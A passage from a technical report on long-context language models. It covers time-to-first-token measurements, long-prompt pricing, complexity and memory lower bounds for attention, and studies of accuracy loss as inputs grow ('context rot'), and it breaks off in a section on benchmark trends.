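The designs with the smallest caches lose direct access to most of the input. Sparse attention keeps that access and greatly reduces how much of the cache the model reads, but it doesn't reduce the memory a provider needs.

### How delay grows in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of their main models, but outsiders can time the models' responses. In 2026 Epoch AI measured the time to first token for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The inputs ranged from about 50,000 tokens up to 900,000 for the Claude models and 850,000 for the GPT models.

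Each prompt contained text from Project Gutenberg and an instruction to answer immediately with the word "OK". Epoch AI turned reasoning off, so at long lengths the delay came mostly from prefill. Every prompt opened with the same 2,050 or so tokens, which the provider had already stored. A new 16-digit number came next, to prevent the provider from reusing anything later in the prompt. The shared opening made the timings much less erratic, possibly because it kept requests going to the same group of machines.

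Epoch AI sent 262 requests one at a time and shuffled the lengths within each round, so that a busy period would not affect only the long prompts. It then fitted the curve

delay = α + βx + γx²,

where x is the input length in millions of tokens. If γ is zero, each extra token adds the same delay. If γ is positive, extra tokens take longer and longer to process.

| Model | γ | 95% interval for γ | Fitted delay at 100,000 tokens | Fitted delay at 850,000 tokens |
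|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 | 1.3 s | 11.2 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 | 1.9 s | 18.0 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.6 | 8.6 to 16.2 | 3.6 s | 27.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 | 1.8 s | 11.5 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 | 3.8 s | 20.2 s |

Epoch AI added GPT-6 Astra later. All three OpenAI models in the table show a clear quadratic component, and Sonnet 5 is close to linear. Two other statistical methods, which treated part of the delay as time spent in queues, showed the same pattern for the four original models.

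The evidence on Opus 5 is weaker because it comes from only 48 noisy requests. It is consistent with linear growth, as Epoch AI says, but the interval also includes a curve as steep as Terra's.

Sonnet 5's processing time grows linearly with input length, while Terra's starts lower but rises more and more steeply. At 850,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 takes slightly longer than Terra. Its linear growth would give it a clear advantage only on inputs longer than either model accepts.

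Epoch AI infers that full attention plays a much smaller part in the Claude models. That is a reasonable reading of the Sonnet 5 data and fits the spread of hybrid designs. But a provider could also flatten the curve by assigning more chips to longer prompts, and outsiders cannot rule that out from timings.

OpenAI's curve can change from one version to the next. γ fell 59%, from 11.7 for GPT-6 Sol to 4.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The newer version took about a second longer at 50,000 tokens but was 2.3 seconds faster at 850,000.

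Epoch AI also extended the fitted curves to ten million tokens as a stress test, not a forecast. On those curves, Terra would take about 14 minutes to begin its answer and Sol about 19, compared with a little over two minutes for Sonnet 5 and nearly four for Opus 5. The Claude figures assume that γ is exactly zero, but measurements that stop below a million tokens cannot establish how a model would behave at ten million. If Sonnet 5's γ were at the top of its interval, the quadratic term would add only about one second at 900,000 tokens but more than two minutes at ten million, roughly doubling the wait.

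### What developers charge

OpenAI charges twice the normal rate for input and 1.5 times the normal rate for output on GPT-5.6 requests above 272,000 tokens. Willison noted in March 2026 that Google also charged more for long prompts to Gemini 3.1 Pro, starting at 200,000 tokens. Anthropic charges the same rate per token across its whole million-token window.

Even at a flat rate, a long context is expensive when software sends it repeatedly. Providers can keep the KV cache of a repeated passage between requests and charge less for reusing it. In an example from Epoch AI, a request to Opus 5 with 100,000 cached tokens, 1,000 new ones and a 1,000-token answer costs about 8 cents. With 900,000 cached tokens, it costs 48 cents. A coding session that sent 100 such requests would cost about $8 with the shorter context and $48 with the longer one.

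Prices roughly match the measured delays, since OpenAI has both the steeper curves and the surcharge, but the two don't always change together. Between 250,000 and 275,000 tokens, Terra's fitted delay rises by about 10%, while the charge for input more than doubles because the request has crossed the surcharge threshold of 272,000 tokens. Nothing in the computation changes suddenly at that point. Anthropic dropped its surcharge in March 2026 for models that were already on sale, so the price fell without any change of model. Developers set prices partly to attract customers or to steer them towards shorter prompts, so a price can be above or below what the request costs to serve.

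### What theory rules out

Computer scientists have studied whether full attention must take quadratic time. An algorithm is "truly subquadratic" if its running time on n tokens grows no faster than n raised to a fixed power below 2, such as n^1.99. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) restates a 2023 result by Josh Alman and Zhao Song for a head dimension that grows in proportion to log n. If the numbers in the queries and keys stay well below √(log n), an algorithm can approximate attention in almost linear time. Once they reach that size, no truly subquadratic algorithm can do so, provided that the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true.

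The hypothesis is about logic puzzles in which each condition involves a limited number of yes-or-no variables. Under the hypothesis, as that limit rises, no method can do substantially better than trying every combination of values.

A problem called orthogonal vectors links the puzzles to attention. A puzzle's v variables can be divided into two halves, each with 2^(v/2) possible partial answers. Each partial answer is represented by a vector with a 0 for each condition it satisfies and a 1 for each condition it doesn't. Two partial answers, one from each half, solve the puzzle together if no condition has a 1 in both vectors, which makes the vectors orthogonal. With N = 2^(v/2) partial answers for each half, checking all the pairs takes about N² = 2^v steps. An algorithm that could find an orthogonal pair in N^1.9 steps could solve the puzzle in about 2^(0.95v) steps, which the hypothesis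 rules out for puzzles with long enough conditions.

The remaining step is to use attention to find the pair. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, do this by solving a related problem, finding the largest product between a query and any key. They use the keys as values too, and scale up the queries until the softmax average of the products is within one-eighth of the largest. The products are whole numbers, so rounding recovers the largest one exactly. A fast algorithm for attention would therefore also solve this search problem quickly, and through it the orthogonal vectors problem.

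*On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) also proved quadratic lower bounds under the same hypothesis. In September 2026, *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* showed that even very rough approximations need quadratic time if the hypothesis holds.

A few weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the hypothesis by publishing an algorithm that is faster than trying every combination. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that solves puzzles with three variables per condition in time 2^o(n), where n is the number of variables and o(n) is an exponent that grows more slowly than n. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) explains that both algorithms extend to longer conditions, so they also refute the strong hypothesis.

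The proofs about attention can no longer rely on their original premise, but most of their reasoning still applies. Huang and Chen point out that the main lower bounds were derived through the orthogonal vectors problem, so they still hold if that problem is hard. Chukhin notes that the new algorithms are not known to solve orthogonal vectors any faster. A fast method for orthogonal vectors would give a fast method for the puzzles, but a fast method for the puzzles might not help with orthogonal vectors. The September result relies on a different problem, finding an approximately closest pair of vectors, but theorists already knew that either both problems can be solved in truly subquadratic time or neither can.

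One of the main reasons for believing that the orthogonal vectors problem is hard no longer holds. The remaining reason is that nobody has found a fast algorithm despite many attempts. That deserves somewhat less weight than it did in September, because another long-standing assumption, about finding three numbers that sum to zero, also proved false in October.

None of this gives engineers a faster way to run a model. The new puzzle algorithms are slower than existing ones at any size that could occur in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) reduced the size at which Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older methods on one class of puzzles from about 2^33,858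 clauses to 2^420, which is still more than a computer could store.

Truly subquadratic algorithms for attention exist when the head dimension, d, is fixed. Huang and Chen found one whose running time grows roughly as n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1)). This is almost linear in two or three dimensions. But Llama's heads have 128 dimensions, which gives an exponent of about 1.97. For a million tokens, that would reduce the computation by a factor of only 1.5, before counting the extra work that the formula leaves out.

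The lower bounds also limited practical systems less than they seem to. They concern worst-case inputs, and real text may be easier. They apply to softmax attention, so they never ruled out sliding windows or linear attention, which compute different functions.

### What a fixed memory cannot hold

Haris and Onak (2025) proved in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* that any algorithm that generates text with attention needs memory proportional to the number of tokens, n, times the head dimension, as long as that dimension is at least proportional to log n. Their proof does not rely on any unproved assumption.

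The proof uses a result about communication, which *Visual Autoregressive Transformers Must Use Ω(n²d) Memory* (2025) sets out for a related case. Alice has a string of n bits and sends Bob a single message. Bob must then name the bit at a position Alice did not know in advance, and be right at least 60% of the time. The length of her message must be proportional to n, because Bob might need the bit at any position.

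Alice encodes her string of bits as keys and values, runs the model on them and sends Bob the model's memory as her message. Bob then enters a query that picks out the position he wants. If the memory were much smaller than the string, he could not get reliable answers. This argument does not depend on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis.

A table of fixed size, as used in linear attention, therefore cannot reproduce full attention on every input, but the counting argument does not prove that it must fail at today's lengths. A version of Llama 3.1 70B with linear attention in every layer would have about 168 million bits of fixed memory. A random token from Llama's vocabulary carries 17 bits, so exact recall would become impossible at about ten million random tokens. Ordinary text is more predictable and could, in principle, be compressed further. In practice, it is hard to train a model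 to use such a small memory well when the user's question isn't known in advance.

### Whether scarce memory holds windows at a million tokens

In 2024 Google tested Gemini 1.5 Pro at ten million tokens, but Epoch AI reports that it did not release that version because of the cost. In an exchange from the time, quoted in *The One and a Half Gemini*, Guido Appenzeller remarked that the stored state for such an input would take up many gigabytes. Sholto Douglas of Google DeepMind answered that keeping the delay acceptable would have been difficult without Google's own chips and the fast connections between them. If Gemini's cache were like Llama's, ten million tokens would need 3.3 TB, but Google has not published the design details needed to calculate the actual figure.

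Swyx's forecast rests on a stronger argument, that memory chips are in short supply, which would affect every developer. On the Latent Space podcast, swyx called the shortage a physical constraint that software could not overcome and doubted that providers could even double their context windows.

The cache figures support part of this argument. When memory is scarce, a million-token request displaces many short requests that the same chips could have served. But a doubling is possible, since Grok 4.20 and SubQ Savant both accept more than a million tokens. The shortage may also have prolonged the plateau in context windows, but it did not start it, because the plateau began in 2024 and memory chips became scarce only in late 2025.

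Software can also reduce memory use more than swyx allowed. A hybrid design with three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer would cut Llama's cache to a quarter of its size, and storing the cache in one-byte numbers would halve what remained. At a million tokens, the cache would then take up 41 GB, slightly less than the existing model needs for 131,072 tokens. These changes may reduce accuracy somewhat, but several developers already sell hybrid models. Epoch AI thought that the costs of long inputs "don't seem insurmountable", and for memory, these figures make that view more plausible than a standstill of five or ten years.

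The most ambitious claims for more efficient designs should still be treated with caution. The Next Web reports that Subquadratic announced a model able to read up to 12 times as much text as its leading rivals, and that independent tests later supported much of the company's account. The model it put on sale in December 2026 accepts only about four times as much.

Designs that need less computation have not led the largest developers to offer longer windows either. Claude Sonnet 5 shows almost no quadratic delay and Anthropic charges no premium for long prompts, yet the model's window is also a million tokens. The memory needed for the KV cache may be part of the reason. Another may be that customers would gain little from a longer window, because models use long inputs less accurately than short ones.

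## Experiments that change only the length of the input

Language models usually become less accurate as their inputs get longer, even when the whole input fits in the context window. Researchers call this "context rot". To measure it, they take a question that a model can answer from a short passage, add other text around the passage, and ask the question again.

Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly when each comes with the one-page letter that contains its answer. Researchers then put each letter among 300 pages of unrelated letters, and the model gets 70 right. The questions and the letters that answer them haven't changed, so the added pages must have caused the 20-point drop. Comparing questions about letters with questions about whole novels would not isolate the effect of length, because questions about novels are often harder.

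Adding pages to the input still changes more than its length. Some of the new text may resemble the answer, and the answer may end up further from the question. Much of the research since 2023 has tried to work out which of these changes makes models perform worse.

### Early tests, 2023 to 2025

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models 2,655 real Google queries, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its place in the list. Models did best when that passage came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%, in the worst cases to below the 56.1% the model scored with no passages. The 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5 Turbo did almost exactly as well as the 4,000-token version on inputs that fitted both, so a longer context window did not help.

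Position seems to matter less in newer models, at least for simple searches. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models, tried a hidden sentence in 11 positions and found that its position made no notable difference.

By 2024 most models could pass the basic needle test, in which a model must retrieve one odd sentence hidden in a long text. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder test with 13 tasks, including finding several needles at once, ignoring decoys, following a chain of variables (X2 = X1, X3 = X2 and so on) and picking out the most common words. Of the 17 models tested, all with advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, only ten scored above 85.6% on inputs of 32,000 tokens. That threshold was the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, on inputs of 4,000 tokens.

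Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model in RULER, scored 96.7% at 4,000 tokens and 94.4% at 128,000, so a steep decline over that range was not inevitable even in 2024. By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter model LWM had a window of a million tokens but scored only 82.3% at 4,000.

In most needle tests, the question and the hidden sentence share words, so a model can find the sentence by matching them. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap. One of its questions asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on very short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

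Chroma points out that 72.4% of the question-and-needle pairs in NoLiMa require outside knowledge, so the test measures more than the ability to search. But the required knowledge is the same at every input length, so it cannot by itself explain why performance declines as the input grows.

### How the threshold changes the usable length

RULER's scores show how much a model's usable length depends on the accuracy a user needs. GPT-4 scored 96.6% at 4,000 tokens, 96.3% at 8,000, 95.2% at 16,000, 93.2% at 32,000, 87.0% at 64,000 and 81.2% at 128,000. Someone who needs 95% accuracy can therefore give it up to 16,000 tokens, while someone who will accept 80% can fill the whole window. The table lists usable lengths, worked out in the same way, for three other models that Hsieh and colleagues tested.

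| Accuracy required | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 16,000 | under 4,000 |
| 90% | 32,000 | at least 128,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| 85.6% | 64,000 | at least 128,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| 80% | 128,000 | at least 128,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |

Lowering the required score from 95% to 80% makes GPT-4's usable length eight times as long, but Llama's only four times as long. The two models have the same usable length at every threshold except the lowest. Tiny changes in the threshold can also matter, because each length RULER tests is double the previous one. Raising the required score from 87.0% to 87.1% halves GPT-4's usable length, from 64,000 tokens to 32,000.

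The choice of task can matter even more. GPT-4o is newer than the GPT-4 in the table and has the same advertised window of 128,000 tokens. But on NoLiMa, it kept at least 90% of its short-input score only up to 4,000 tokens, 80% up to 16,000 and 70% up to 32,000.

### Chroma's study of 18 models

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Qwen3. It kept each task the same as the input grew, unlike tests such as GraphWalks, in which a longer input also means a larger network to search. Chroma sells retrieval software, which finds relevant passages so that a model does not have to read everything, so it benefits commercially if people believe that long inputs work badly. However, it published its code so that others can repeat the tests.

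In the main experiment, Chroma hid a sentence in a collection of essays or research papers and asked models a question that the sentence answered. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" Chroma wrote eight versions of the answer, some worded much like the question and others much vaguer, and tested each at eight input lengths. In short inputs, the stronger models did well even with the vague versions. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the vague versions than for the close ones.

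Chroma then added decoys, such as advice from a college professor or the worst advice from the same classmate. One decoy lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer inputs. When they failed, Claude models often replied that they could not find an answer, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer.

The strangest result was that all 18 models did better at finding a hidden sentence when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences into random order. Chroma had thought the hidden sentence might stand out more in a well-ordered essay, where it interrupts the argument. It suggests that the structure of a text may affect how attention works, but it did not look inside the models to check. If the result holds more widely, tests that use jumbled sentences as padding underestimate how much performance drops on real documents.

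A more realistic test used 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. The full histories averaged 113,000 tokens, and Chroma prepared short versions of about 300 tokens containing only the relevant parts. Every model did much better on the short versions. Letting models reason before answering improved both scores but did not close the gap.

Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer when unsure. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. Counting such replies as errors is fair, but a user may find them less harmful than a made-up date.

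In the last test, models had to copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times but included one different word, such as a single "apples" among thousands of "apple". Chroma used seven pairs of words and tested 1,090 combinations of length and position for each pair. It scored each copy by the number of edits needed to turn it into the original. All the models copied less accurately as the text grew. Some Gemini models began to produce random words at around 500 to 750 words, and in one long copy Qwen3-8B wrote unrelated text about needing a break and possibly going to the beach.

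Chroma excluded GPT-3.5 Turbo because it produced no output for 60% of the copying tasks. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.9% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 declined 2.6%. This test measures reading less directly than the others because the answer has to be as long as the input. A model might read 10,000 words accurately and still lose its place while writing them out.

Chroma presents most of its accuracy results as charts without exact values, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) misdescribes the study as work on "context rotation strategies", which Chroma did not test.

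### Ruling out failed searches

A wrong answer about a long document may mean that the model never found the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether accuracy still falls as the input grows when the model can find the passage. They took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the information needed and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word, and counted even one wrong character as a failure.

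The researchers used four kinds of problem: multiple-choice questions from a test called MMLU, school mathematics from GSM8K, programming from HumanEval, and sums of three variables chosen from a list of 50. They also repeated the experiment with blank spaces instead of essays as filler. In a third version, they blocked the model's attention to the filler but numbered the remaining tokens as if it were still there. The model then had the same words as in the short problem, but with a gap of 30,000 positions in the middle.

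The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with losses in percentage points at 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Task | Accuracy on short input | Loss with essays | Loss with spaces | Loss with hidden filler | Perfect recitation with essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 63.2% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 97.0% |
| School mathematics | 87.8% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 89.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 89.2% |
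| Sums of variables | 96.0% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 83.0% |

The multiple-choice result is the most convincing. The model recited 97% of the problems perfectly, so failing to find the text can explain at most 3 of the 24 points of accuracy it lost, assuming it finds the text equally well when it isn't asked to recite. Recitation also got worse in the other three tasks. In programming and sums of variables, it fell much less than accuracy did. In school mathematics, it fell by 10 points and accuracy by 12, so failing to find the text could explain most of that loss.

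In one example of a failure, the model had to find x3 given that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it repeated all these facts and worked out that x2 was 100, but then concluded that the value of x2 was unknown.

To test whether distance caused the drop, Du and colleagues moved the spaces to the start, so that the information came directly before the question. Llama still lost between 7 and 20 points at 30,000 tokens. Another test also suggested that the length of the input itself was the problem. When Mistral 7B first copied out the relevant text and then worked from the copy alone, its score on the mathematics problems at 26,250 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

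Accuracy was much steadier in the larger commercial models, although the researchers tested them only with spaces and did not test their recitation. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points in mathematics and 1 in multiple choice, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points in mathematics. The Claude results are harder to trust. Claude's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. That is worse than guessing among four options, and the probable cause is a problem with the format of its answers. The paper also gives identical numbers for Claude in programming and in sums of variables, which is almost certainly a copying error.

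### Length or competing text

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, November 2026) disputes the idea that length itself causes the harm. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. At each length, Liu filled the same positions with either neutral material (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or similar statements about other codes.

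Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answered at least 96% of the questions correctly at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens when the filler was neutral. With similar statements in the same positions, its accuracy was between 11% and 21%.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of similar statements, because some of them also contradicted the correct one. Liu chose the subjects of the filler statements at random from 51 nouns, so about 50 statements in a typical input of 32,000 tokens gave a different code for the river. If a text gives the river several codes, the question has no clearly right answer. In shorter inputs, some of which had no contradictions, similar statements alone did little harm. Accuracy was between 97% and 100% without a contradiction and between 25% and 52% with at least one. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so Liu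 could not test whether merely similar statements became harmful in longer texts.

RULER suggests that needles about other subjects can lower accuracy even when none of them contradicts the right one. Hsieh and colleagues filled the whole input with such needles. At 256,000 tokens, Yi-34B's accuracy was about 40 points lower than in the easier versions of the test, and the model often returned a value located near the correct needle.

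Liu also criticises the experiments with hidden filler. In the secret-code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. Hiding text leaves a gap in the position numbers that never occurs in training, which may explain the loss. Blank spaces are also unusual. On multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of ordinary filler and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of spaces.

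That weakens two of the controls that Du and colleagues used, but not their results with essays, because essays are ordinary visible text. Llama's score on the multiple-choice questions fell by 21 points with just 7,500 tokens of essays in the input. Liu did not test visible filler on such questions beyond 4,096 tokens and accepts that length may still affect reasoning.

The two papers are compatible if neutral text does little harm when a model only has to look up a fact but more when it has to reason. Testing this would require giving a large current model a reasoning task with 30,000 tokens of neutral, visible text, and neither paper includes such a test.

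Dhara and Sheth also found that longer inputs reduced accuracy more on complex questions than on simple ones. They tested GPT-4.1 on SQuAD, where one passage contains the answer, and HotpotQA, where the reader has to combine facts from two passages. As the input grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD and from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA. The drop on HotpotQA was about four times as large as the drop on SQuAD, although Dhara and Sheth describe it in their abstract as nearly twice as large.

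Length probably explains only part of the HotpotQA result. The researchers kept an extract of at most 256 tokens around the answer, which may leave out the other passage needed to answer the question. If so, the model has to guess the missing information, and each added passage gives it another chance to guess wrong. It would be surprising if length alone caused a loss of 27 points at 2,048 tokens in a model that accepts a million.

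### Proposed causes

**Diluted attention and distractors.** Other text can take attention away from the passage that matters. If the passage has an attention score of s and the other tokens have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the passage's share is

share = eˢ / (eˢ + eˢ¹ + eˢ² + …).

The table shows this calculation for invented scores. The passage counts as a single token, neutral tokens score zero, and a rival scores the same as the passage.

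| Score of the passage | Other text | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 32,000 neutral tokens | 84% |
| 12 | 32,000 neutral tokens and one rival | 46% |
| 12 | 32,000 neutral tokens and ten rivals | 9% |
| 8 | 1,000 neutral tokens | 75% |
| 8 | 32,000 neutral tokens | 9% |

Thousands of neutral tokens do little harm when the passage clearly matches the question, but a few competing passages do a lot. If the match is weaker, neutral text alone can keep the model from finding the passage. This fits Liu's results, in which the question repeats the wording of the evidence, and would also explain why accuracy falls faster in NoLiMa and with Chroma's vaguer sentences.

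The measurements partly support this. Across 126,473 trials, Liu recorded how much attention the model gave to the evidence. Attention explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in how much the model's performance dropped from the short input, while the length of the text explained at most 8%. But Liu did not manipulate attention, so low attention might accompany the errors without causing them.

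Diluted attention cannot fully explain why accuracy falls as the input grows. In a deliberately crude model by Dhara and Sheth, the relevant passage's share of attention equals its share of the tokens, and the chance of success shrinks in proportion. Growing the input from 256 to 2,048 tokens would then cut accuracy on single-passage questions to an eighth of its original level. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by only about a tenth, so GPT-4.1 must be directing most of its attention to the relevant passage.

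Most current models encode a token's position by rotating its queries and keys, so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. *Lost in the Middle* showed that moving the answer within an input of fixed length could change accuracy. The hidden-filler experiments show that a gap in the position numbering can harm performance even when the model has no extra text to read.

Changing the position encoding can raise accuracy, but it does little to reduce the decline as the input grows. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports a method that raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. With or without the method, the model lost about half of its accuracy between those two lengths.

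*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposes that training on long texts rarely teaches a model that important information can be anywhere in the text. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on artificial questions whose answers depended on segments of about 128 tokens within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model became much better at using information from the middle of its input. Because the method changes only the training data, this is direct evidence that training causes at least some of the position effect.

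Training on longer texts does not by itself guarantee better performance on long inputs. In RULER, a version of LWM trained on texts of up to a million tokens did worse at 256,000 tokens than one trained on texts of up to 512,000. Model size helped more consistently. Yi's 34-billion-parameter model scored higher on short inputs than its 6-billion-parameter model and declined less as the inputs grew, although both were trained on the same data with the same context window.

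These causes can easily combine. A model trained on few long examples may give the right passage a lower score when that passage is far away, and competing passages or filler can then draw attention from it more easily.

### Whether training on longer texts harms other abilities

Better long-context training might have its own drawback. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small models from scratch on long books, with windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. They trained each model on 10 billion tokens in total and then tested it on short tasks, so this experiment concerns the length of the training text, not that of the user's input.

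Scores on general language and knowledge questions rose until the training window reached about 2,048 tokens and then fell. The ability to predict ordinary text peaked at around 8,192 tokens. The same pattern appeared in models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters.

Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to store a fact in its parameters if it can usually find the fact earlier in the text. To test whether long windows were harmful for some other reason, they built windows of the same length from unrelated 512-token pieces. Prediction then neither improved nor got worse as the window grew, which supports the idea that useful distant information causes both the gain and the later loss.

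They found a similar trade-off when they gave existing Qwen3 models further training on exam questions. Some models trained with eight documents on each question's subject, and others trained with eight documents on different subjects. The first group did better when a later question came with helpful documents, but without them it scored 3.7 to 7.5 points lower than the second group. Misleading documents also led the first group to wrong answers more often.

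It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest commercial models. The largest model that the researchers trained from scratch had 750 million parameters, and its training data was 2.5 billion tokens of books repeated four times. Released models provide some support, since the long-window versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 did worse on short tasks than their short-window versions. But the long-window versions had also received extra training, so the window was not the only difference. Worse performance on short tasks could give developers another reason not to enlarge their windows, but no one has measured how large the drop would be for a model like Claude Fable 5.2.

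### What these experiments cannot show

The padding in these experiments is artificial. The short input is designed to contain everything the model needs, so adding text is more likely to hurt than help. In real use, people add documents because one of them might contain something useful. An engineer who gives a model a whole codebase may lose some accuracy on each detail but gain the one file that explains the bug, and these experiments cannot show whether that gain outweighs the loss.

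The models are also old or small. Chroma's study, from July 2025, covers the widest range of leading models, all of which have since been replaced. Liu's main experiments used models with at most 3 billion parameters, and Dhara and Sheth used GPT-4.1, from April 2025. None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 performed steadily in the tests with spaces, which suggests that the large losses in small models are a poor guide to current ones.

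Finally, nearly all the tests give the model one pass over the input and one chance to answer. An agent can search the text again, reopen a file or copy the relevant lines into a short note before it answers. Mistral 7B's score nearly doubled at 26,250 tokens when it did something similar, so a one-pass test may greatly underestimate what the same model can do when it can go back to the documents.

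## Long-input test scores across successive models

Models now use long inputs much more accurately than they did in 2025, at least when finding the right passage among similar ones. In June 2025, the best model on the hardest version of the MRCR test scored above 80% only on inputs of 8,000 tokens. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens, and in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on inputs of between half a million and a million tokens.

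The rate of growth is much harder to establish. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated it at about 3,000-fold a year, compared with 30-fold for context windows. The 3,000-fold estimate depends heavily on a few models and on how Epoch AI converted test scores into lengths.

### What the tests require

In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for short pieces of writing. In an example from *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), the user asks several times for a riddle about cars, with other requests in between. At the end, the user asks the model to copy the sixth riddle exactly, with a random string of letters in front. A reply without the string scores zero. Otherwise, a program scores the reply from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the correct riddle.

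The needles are the pieces that answer the same request, and the test has versions with two, four and eight of them. With two needles, a model that finds both but can't tell which came first will be right half the time by guessing. To average 80%, it has to know the answer in 60% of cases with two needles, or about 77% with eight, and guess in the rest. Partial credit lowers both figures slightly, because a wrong needle shares some wording with the right one. For the same reason, an MRCR score of 78% does not mean that 78% of the answers were correct.

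GraphWalks fills the input with a long list of links between nodes, each named by a string of hexadecimal digits. In the "parents" version, the model must name every node that links to a given one, which it can do in one pass through the list. In the breadth-first search (BFS) version, it must name all the nodes a certain number of links away from a starting node. One pass is not enough for that, because the second link in a chain may come earlier in the list than the first.

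GraphWalks uses the F1 score, which penalizes both missing and wrong nodes. If the correct answer has four nodes and the model names five, three of which are correct, then 60% of its nodes are right and it has found 75% of the answer. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two percentages, 67%.

Fiction.liveBench asks questions about a story, to measure how well a model understands a narrative. Its longest inputs are 192,000 tokens.

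### How Epoch AI measured usable length

Epoch AI combined Fiction.liveBench with the two-needle version of MRCR. For each model and each test, it fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length:

accuracy = a − b · ln(length).

Setting accuracy to 80% and solving for length gives

L₈₀ = e^((a − 0.8) / b).

Suppose a model scores 90% at 8,000 tokens and loses two percentage points each time the input doubles. It reaches 80% after five doublings, so its L₈₀ is 256,000 tokens. The straight lines fitted the real scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.79.

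Epoch AI then averaged the two lengths for each model. It had story scores for 37 models and MRCR scores for 49, but only 30 models had both. For the others, it estimated the missing length from the one it had. These estimates are rough because, on a logarithmic scale, the length on one test accounts for only 37% of the variation in length on the other.

Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the ten longest lengths at each release date, as it had for context windows. The line shows growth of 3,000-fold a year, or a doubling about every month, with a 90% interval of 200-fold to 20,000-fold a year. Epoch AI concluded that usable length was probably growing faster than context windows, but that the rate was hard to estimate precisely.

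The headline figure was a rise of more than 250-fold in nine months. This probably describes a fitted trend line, since refitting the line to the 30 entries that Epoch AI marks as leading gives a 258-fold rise over the 254 days of data, or 2,900-fold a year. The best individual result rose 128-fold, about half as much, from 6,855 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 to 876,930 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025.

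### Why the rate is so uncertain

The four entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how unstable the measure is.

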